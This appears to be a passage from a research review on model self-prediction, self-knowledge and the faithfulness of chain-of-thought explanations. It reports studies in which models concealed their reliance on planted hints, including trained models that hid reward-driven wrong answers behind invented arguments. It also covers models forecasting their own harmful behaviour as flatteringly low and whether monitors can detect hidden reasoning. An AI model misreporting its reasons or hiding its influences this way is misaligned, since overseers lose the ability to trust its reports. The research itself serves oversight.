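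|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

People were therefore much worse at finding errors in the format they liked best. But structure alone can't explain this, because they found most of the errors when the solution was a series of smaller problems. The formats also differed in length and wording, and each person checked only one solution per format, so every percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgments. The participants checked finished answers to short problems, which is easier than comparing a plan with a long log of an agent's actions.

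In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which comes closer to that situation, 36 people supervised an agent that wrote code containing hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't run the check that would have exposed the defect. Their success at finding defects varied greatly from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same.

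## Testing whether models can predict their own behaviour

A written plan is also a prediction of what the agent will do. Researchers can test such predictions by asking a model what it would do in some situation and comparing its answer with what it does. Good self-prediction would help an agent whenever the outcome of an action depends on what the agent does later. For example, a professor deciding whether to agree to review a book needs to predict whether he would write the review.

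A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without self-knowledge. If it predicts that it would refuse to help build a bomb, it is probably right, but anyone who has read about chatbots could have predicted the same. To show self-knowledge, the model's predictions have to be more accurate than predictions that don't require it, such as another model's predictions of the same behaviour.

### Models trained to predict themselves

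Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as what the second word would be, without writing the response. They then trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama 70B, was correct 31.8% of the time. Because both models had learned from the same records, the researchers concluded that the gap came from privileged access, meaning information that models have about themselves and an outside observer lacks.

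In another test, further training changed a model's behaviour. The model's forecasts then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating records of its old behaviour.

Models failed to predict properties of long responses, and self-prediction gave no advantage on sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion), where the two accuracies were 74.5% and 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its likely response internally and then identifies the relevant property. This would explain the pattern, because the second word of a response is much easier to work out in advance than a whole essay.

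Later studies have questioned the result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the comparison should account for how similar the two models are, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles GPT-4o, and this alone could make its predictions more accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the basic design with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on claims about its own behaviour and on claims about the other's. Training improved the predictions, but each model was no better at predicting itself than the other model was. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, from tests of whether a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour.

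### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test without special training. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then insists on a different option. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned its correct answers in each of 23 academic subjects and asked it to forecast these rates. The score was the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every subject, which scores zero because it doesn't distinguish one subject from another.

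Even perfect forecasts would not score 1, because the measured rates depend partly on chance. A model that gives in 30% of the time might do so on four of 20 questions in one test and on eight in the next. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the score that perfect forecasts would get. They simulated repeated measurements and calculated how well these would correlate with each other, which is their reliability. The ceiling is

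$$c = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling on forecast scores is 0.8, so a score of 0.4 is half the ceiling. The researchers left out cases with a reliability below 0.5.

As a control, the researchers gave the models the same information but asked about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' forecasts about themselves matched the behaviour of the model being tested. The table shows the average correlations.

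| Whose behaviour the question was about | Description of the situation | Exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each answering about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself didn't. The small difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Across all pairings of forecasts and behaviour, a model's forecasts matched its own behaviour only slightly better (0.27) than they matched other models' behaviour (0.25). Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without using any forecasts, gave a correlation of 0.53.

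One explanation would be that the models all behave alike, leaving nothing individual to know. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to it:

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, about 56% of the variation is specific to the model. The measured share was about 4% for factual knowledge, because models do badly on the same subjects, and about 97% for breaking policy as an airline's customer-service agent. The models mostly failed to predict this model-specific variation, even for behaviours where it was large.

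The models' forecasts may reflect a little self-knowledge. Forecasts based on the exact questions added some information to the other models' average, mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy. But that information could also come from reading the questions in a way that average doesn't capture.

Models showed no advantage over another model in predicting their own behaviour from records of it. When a model was given examples of its measured behaviour in other situations, its forecasts correlated 0.19 with its actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from the same record. The most capable models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an improvement.

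### A flattering bias

Asking a model about itself, rather than about AI agents in general, changed how high its forecasts were. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, forecasts made from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself. Forecasts made from the exact questions were 9 points lower. On factual knowledge, where a high rate means good performance, forecasts were higher when the question was about the model.

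The bias seems to come partly from how models interpret the question. In a separate comparison of wordings, 72% of forecasts about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI in general. Models tend to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy ("I would not") and the general question with an estimate of how often the behaviour happens. Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend asking the general question when the behaviour can't be measured directly.

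### Why agents are harder to forecast

In the airline evaluation, a simulated customer asks for something that company policy forbids and keeps pushing for up to 40 steps. A model forecasting its own behaviour sees only the opening situation, but whether it breaks the policy also depends on what the customer writes later, what the model's tools return and what the model has already done. A forecast may therefore be poor because long interactions are hard to predict, not just because the model lacks self-knowledge.

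The airline tests are also the main exception to the general pattern. When models were shown the opening situation, their forecasts about themselves did better than general forecasts at predicting policy violations (a correlation of 0.11 compared with −0.09) and transfers to a human (0.22 compared with 0.02). But each model's correlation is based on only seven scenarios, so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. In several other agentic cases, the most capable models never misbehaved, so there were no differences to predict.

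For extreme scenarios such as blackmail, running a model on newly generated scenarios of the same kind predicted its behaviour better than its own forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.18. But this method averaged only 0.14 across all the evaluations, partly because a generated scenario may not put the model under the same pressure.

### Training a model to know itself

A developer could try to solve the problem by training a model on records of its own behaviour, but the training also changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how much more often they agreed with a statement when agreeing meant answering "yes" instead of "no". After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour (correlations of 0.95 and 0.85). Gemma-4-31B's behaviour changed much less, and its forecasts matched its old and new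 behaviour about equally well.

The improvements didn't transfer broadly to other behaviours. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to report its second word because the forward pass already contains information about that word, whereas no single forward pass contains the rate at which the model gives in across hundreds of conversations. This explanation would reconcile their results with those of Binder and colleagues, who mostly asked about single responses.

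### Predicting later words and choices

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict their own single responses without being trained to do so. In one task, a model had to name a particular word among the first ten of its response, without writing the response first. Llama 3.3 70B was right 60.4% of the time and GPT-4o 55.8%. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. However, unlike GPT-4o in the earlier study, the other models had not learned from records of the behaviour they were predicting, which put them at a disadvantage unrelated to privileged access.

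Another task is closer to planning. The researchers gave models ethical dilemmas with two options and had them reason in writing before choosing, ten times per dilemma, to measure how often they chose each option. They then told the models not to reason and asked them either to choose immediately or to predict what they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

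The measure of closeness makes this less convincing. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p_A \ln\frac{p_A}{q_A} + p_B \ln\frac{p_B}{q_B}$$

Suppose a model chooses A 70% of the time after reasoning, but 99% of the time when it answers at once. The divergence between the two is 0.78. A prediction of 50% for each option, which requires no knowledge, has a divergence of only 0.08. A model could therefore do well just by being less confident when asked for a prediction.

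Naphade and colleagues also found that Qwen3-32B spreads its attention more widely over the dilemma when predicting, and they suggest that this leads to a broader analysis. If so, the model might be thinking about the dilemma more carefully without needing to represent its own future choice.

### Noticing a planted concept

A model could forecast its behaviour from general knowledge without any access to its activations. It could also detect something unusual in its activations without knowing what it will do next. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this second ability in Claude models by using steering to plant concepts in their activations:

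1. He calculated a steering direction for a word such as "dust" by comparing the model's activations for it with the average for other words.
2. He told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", and asked whether it detected one.
3. On some trials, he steered the model with this direction while it answered.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified it correctly.

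The model had to report the injection first so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

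In another experiment, Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant to write therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, where a latent plan for the word would have been.

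In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such reports show a model monitoring its own states, because the model might only be detecting that something is unusual. To test this, they added trials in which an ordinary prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The models still couldn't reliably distinguish the prompts from injected thoughts when the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer.

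The researchers couldn't run this test on the original study's Claude models. Confusing the two sources weakens the claim that the models recognise interference with their activations. It doesn't rule out introspection, because a system could detect its own state without knowing what caused it.

Detecting an injection and identifying the concept also seem to be separate abilities. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models in a replication could often detect an injection but made up the concept. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised Qwen-32B's.

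### Forecasting success before a task

The most useful thing an agent can predict about itself when choosing what to do may be whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

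The researchers then offered models nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a task and cost it $1 if it failed. Models could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that thinks it has an 80% chance of success expects to make 60 cents and should accept, but if its real chance is 50%, its average profit will be zero. The models' decisions roughly fitted their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. After seeing its failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many.

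In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer coding agents on 100 harder tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success twice, first from only the task and existing code, then after seeing the proposed solution. The table gives the AUROC for both estimates, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after seeing the solution | AUROC before | AUROC after |
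|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before the work began, Gemini's estimates of success averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Seeing the solution didn't help any of the models rank the tasks, although the differences could be due to chance. One model gave a browser task a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible solution that failed. Asking the model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount.

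Uniform overconfidence does more harm when an agent decides whether to start a task than when it chooses between plans. An agent that overestimates every plan by 40 points will still rank the best plan first. Choosing between plans requires ranking different attempts at the same task, which these experiments didn't test.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated the two kinds of ranking. At every step, a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B wrote its confidence $c$ that it would eventually succeed. Training rewarded it by

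$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rewards honest estimates. If the real chance is 70%, writing 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while writing 1 earns only 0.70.

On recorded runs in three text environments, training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But the step number and the length of the agent's output alone gave 0.79 to 0.86, presumably because failing runs tend to last longer. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained agent's confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81, so the agent had learned to use other information too.

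When the agent trained by acting in ALFWorld, it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had much more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. Some of this difficulty may be unavoidable, since attempts start from the same situation and can diverge by chance. Still, an agent that could only recognise which tasks it would fail would know when to ask for help but have little basis for choosing between two ways of doing a task.

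## Testing the reasons models give

An agent that is bad at forecasting its own behaviour might still give good reasons for what it has just done. Suppose an agent that orders parts picks supplier B from a list and writes that B delivers faster. There are three separate things to check about this reason:

- Did the reasoning cause the choice? If someone cut the reasoning short or altered it, the agent might pick B anyway.
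- Does the reasoning omit a cause? The agent might also favour B because B comes first in the list.
- Does the reason help others predict the agent? Someone who has read it should expect the agent to pick A when A delivers faster.

A reason can pass one of these tests and fail another. For instance, an explanation written after the choice can't have caused it, but may still correctly describe the rule the agent followed.

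*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used forced answering to test whether the reasoning caused the answer. Finding a cause that the reasoning omits takes a different method, because the researcher has to know about that cause from another source.

### Planted hints

One way for researchers to know what influenced a model's answer is to plant the influence themselves. In an experiment published in April 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was invented "metadata" that listed the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint.

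When Claude used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for R1. One group of hints suggested wrongdoing, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system that showed the answer. For these hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

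Anthropic also trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would report it more fully. The rate at which Claude acknowledged using hints rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the test they admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time.

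Later tests on other models gave much higher rates. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put the same six types of hint into 498 questions for 12 open models. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints they used. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

The rate also depends on the type of hint. Across all 12 models, models acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time when the user had suggested an answer and 35.5% of the time when the hint was an answer attributed to the model earlier in the conversation. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

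These percentages are not very exact because they depend on a judgment about what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The results also depend on which text the reader sees. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, though this method can't show whether the model relied on the hint or merely noticed it.

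Hint tests still work on recent models, though *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* warns that they will stop working as better models stop following hints. Dhoot tested 11 models in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them silently followed simple hints more often than expected by chance. The excess was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the full text may mention some of these hints.

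Researchers also disagree about what an unmentioned hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a network does so much computation in parallel that any account of it in words has to leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint may then be incomplete without being false. This seems right when the model gives other reasons that also affected its answer, but it applies poorly to the models trained to follow wrong hints, which often invented arguments for answers they had chosen for the reward. The paper also warns that developers who treat mentions as the goal might train models to talk about hints without making their explanations more accurate.

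### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated influences without planting hints, since most real questions don't contain planted hints. They asked 15 chat models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the correct answer is yes to one and no to the other.

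One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that the comparison meant little for places on different continents, and again answered no, this time incorrectly. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second. Either argument might look reasonable to someone who saw only one of them.

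To separate a bias from random mistakes, the researchers asked each question ten times. They counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The table shows how many of the 4,834 pairs met both conditions.

| Model | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
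| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The figure for Claude with thinking represents only two pairs, yet the same model had failed to mention three quarters of the hints it used. The two tests measure different things. A lean towards "no" is a weak influence that careful reasoning can overcome, and when it does, the model has no influence to disclose. A planted hint is much stronger, and the hint test counts only the cases in which the model used it.

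Arcuschin and colleagues haven't established that the model leans towards an answer before it produces an argument for it. Changing the order of the names might instead lead the model to recall different facts, which might then lead to a different answer. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. In either case, the order of the names affected the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it.

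*Would this change your answer?* describes a similar omission in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The user asked it to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and in one of them it reasoned that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 attempts.

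### Reasoning that has to be written down

A model can use a simple hint in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore argues that the hint experiments are weak evidence about complicated reasoning, which a model can't do without writing. Anthropic had acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require a chain of thought.

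METR tested the argument on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers gave each model clues to mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model had failed each problem ten times out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty, and one of the harder ones gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To test whether a model needed to write out its reasoning to use a clue, the researchers had it solve only the clue and answer immediately. If it almost never succeeded, they counted the clue as requiring written reasoning.

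Whether a model's reasoning counts as faithful depends on what the text has to contain. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then asks what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The text gives a false source for the sum, but a reader can follow the calculation. METR calls such reasoning unfaithful in the strict sense and faithful in a relaxed one. The models were unreliable by the strict standard even with difficult clues, but only three of 21,272 runs with clues that required writing were plausibly unfaithful by the relaxed standard.

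Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. If a model can't work out a clue without writing, and it gets the answer from the clue, the work must be somewhere in the text. The experiment also showed that others could read this work, which might have been in a private shorthand. In March 2026, researchers also found that models have little control over the form of their reasoning, which should make necessary steps harder to disguise.

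Another language model, o3, then read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well when the clue was so easy that the solver didn't need to write about it. o3 probably did well because the problems were too hard for the solver without a clue, so the solver's reasoning contained no valid derivation of the correct answer. Someone monitoring an agent's choice of supplier would not have this advantage, because the agent could easily write a plausible reason for choosing B.

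The models normally ignored most clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. The prompt may also have made them mention clues more often.

Dhoot found a similar contrast without requiring models to use the hints. Dhoot repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Gemini models, with hints that pointed to wrong answers. A simple hint stated the answer. A complex one might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as "(X + D) mod 4", the remainder after dividing by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to C. With complex hints, models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint at close to the rate expected without a hint. The largest excess for any model was 5 percentage points, compared with 38 for simple hints.

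This doesn't show that the models couldn't have followed the complex hints silently. They may simply have been less inclined to bother with a hint that took effort. To measure ability separately, Dhoot calculated how much a model needs written reasoning to solve each kind of hint:

$$\text{necessity} = \text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy when answering at once}$$

Most of the models tested needed to write out their work to multiply numbers of several digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost all could solve small logic puzzles without writing anything out, but GPT-OSS 120B and OLMo3-32B could not. So even if one model has to show its work on a task, another may be able to solve it without doing so.

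Models usually didn't follow a hint silently, even when they could have. The rate of concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and hint in this part of the study, including those where writing was unnecessary. Dhoot suggests that training may have encouraged this openness, in which case different training could remove it.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Looking for omissions can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not whether it is useful. *Counterfactual simulatability* measures usefulness by how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to an altered question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of its tasks was to judge from a short description whether a patient had heart disease. A single trial might go like this:

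1. The model reads about a man in his forties with chest pain and normal cholesterol, and answers that he doesn't have heart disease.
2. An observer sees that answer and has to predict what the model would say if the man were in his sixties. Nothing in the answer shows whether age mattered, so the observer predicts "no" again.
3. The observer then reads the model's explanation, which says that heart disease is unlikely at the man's age, and changes the prediction to "yes".
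4. The researchers put the altered question to the model. If it answers "yes", the explanation has corrected the observer's mistake.

Over many trials, the observer has an accuracy of $A_0$ without explanations and $A_1$ with them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

$$G = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, $G$ is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the observer.

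Explanations from all 18 models helped the observers, which were five other language models, with scores from 11% to 37%. The observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The altered questions came from real records that differed from the original in one or two details, so they described plausible patients, employees or bank customers.

Much of this help didn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced its explanations with those of a different model that had given the same answers, average scores were still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for its own explanations. The difference was consistent across five families of models, which is some evidence of self-knowledge, but weaker than the headline scores might suggest.

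Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle favored letting the car continue again and its explanation hadn't mentioned gender. Scores on these moral dilemmas averaged 6%, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes.

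People gained much less from explanations in a study published a month earlier. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

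The participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. The model's explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned school programmes that provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. But explanations could also lead people away from a correct guess. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and workers in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

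### Why the prediction studies disagree

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, found no benefit from ordinary explanations. The researchers looked through models' responses to real users' prompts for behaviour that seemed odd, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread code that picks a random number. The function `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

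The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour. Five other models then predicted whether particular edits would change that behaviour. The five models did no better with the explanations than with the original conversation alone.

The February and August studies examined explanations of different kinds of behaviour, which probably accounts for much of the difference in their results. A judgment about heart disease depends on a few listed facts, and a sensible explanation names some of them. The August study selected behaviour that a sensible reader wouldn't expect, so a sensible explanation was likely to be wrong. For example, when the word "max" causes a model to misread a range, nothing obvious marks that word as the cause.

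The observers also started with different amounts of information. In February they saw only an answer, so any explanation gave them new information. In August they saw the whole conversation, from which the strongest observer, Claude Opus 4.8, could already predict many of the results. In Hong and Roth's January study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by 15. These gains look far larger than the 2 points for people, but the models could apparently decline to guess, so they may have improved partly by guessing more often.

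The type of explanation also affects how much it helps in predicting a model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24.

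Some of that larger gain comes from information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting one of the other two models. In the January study, though, reasoning written before the answer helped the model observers no more than explanations written afterwards.

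Training models to explain themselves has also had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* trained its models to write reports like those of the investigators, listing causes and the edits that demonstrated them. After training, the models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, who would have done better to rely on their own reading of the conversation. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, many of them false.

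Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, had more success by rewarding a model for explaining its behaviour with rules that matched its responses. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B claimed that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but then wrote an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. After training, another model used the stated rules to predict refusals on unseen requests with 92% accuracy, up from 36%.

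This problem was easier in one respect, because a rule about a broad type of request doesn't have to identify the cause of a single strange response. But the reward probably mattered too. A model that learns to imitate good explanations can learn their style without their accuracy, whereas a wrong rule earned little reward here, however convincing it sounded.

### Reasons given for plans

An agent's reasons for a plan are more trustworthy if it needed to write them out to make the plan. A coding agent can decide to run its tests in one forward pass, so the reason it writes may only justify a choice it has already made. But if the agent can't work out the order of a dozen interdependent changes without writing, and its text works through the dependencies to a correct order, then the text is good evidence of how it found that order.

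An agent's written plan is weaker evidence of why it chose a goal than of how it meant to reach it. In METR's experiment, the arithmetic was nearly always visible even when the text misstated where the numbers had come from. A plan can similarly show every step towards a goal without mentioning what led the agent to choose that goal, or why it preferred one of two equally workable routes. The agent may make those choices within a single forward pass, even when the rest of the plan takes pages.

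Models also differ in what they need to write, and GPT-6 Astra needs to write less than its predecessors. Before relying on an agent's written plans, a developer could test the same model on similar decisions with its reasoning switched off. If it does equally well, the reasons it normally writes deserve less weight.

When the suspected influence is in the prompt, changing it is more reliable than asking the model about it. If the purchasing agent still picks supplier B after B moves from the top of the list to the bottom, B's position at the top probably didn't determine the choice. If the agent switches to the supplier now at the top, its explanation about delivery times was at best incomplete.
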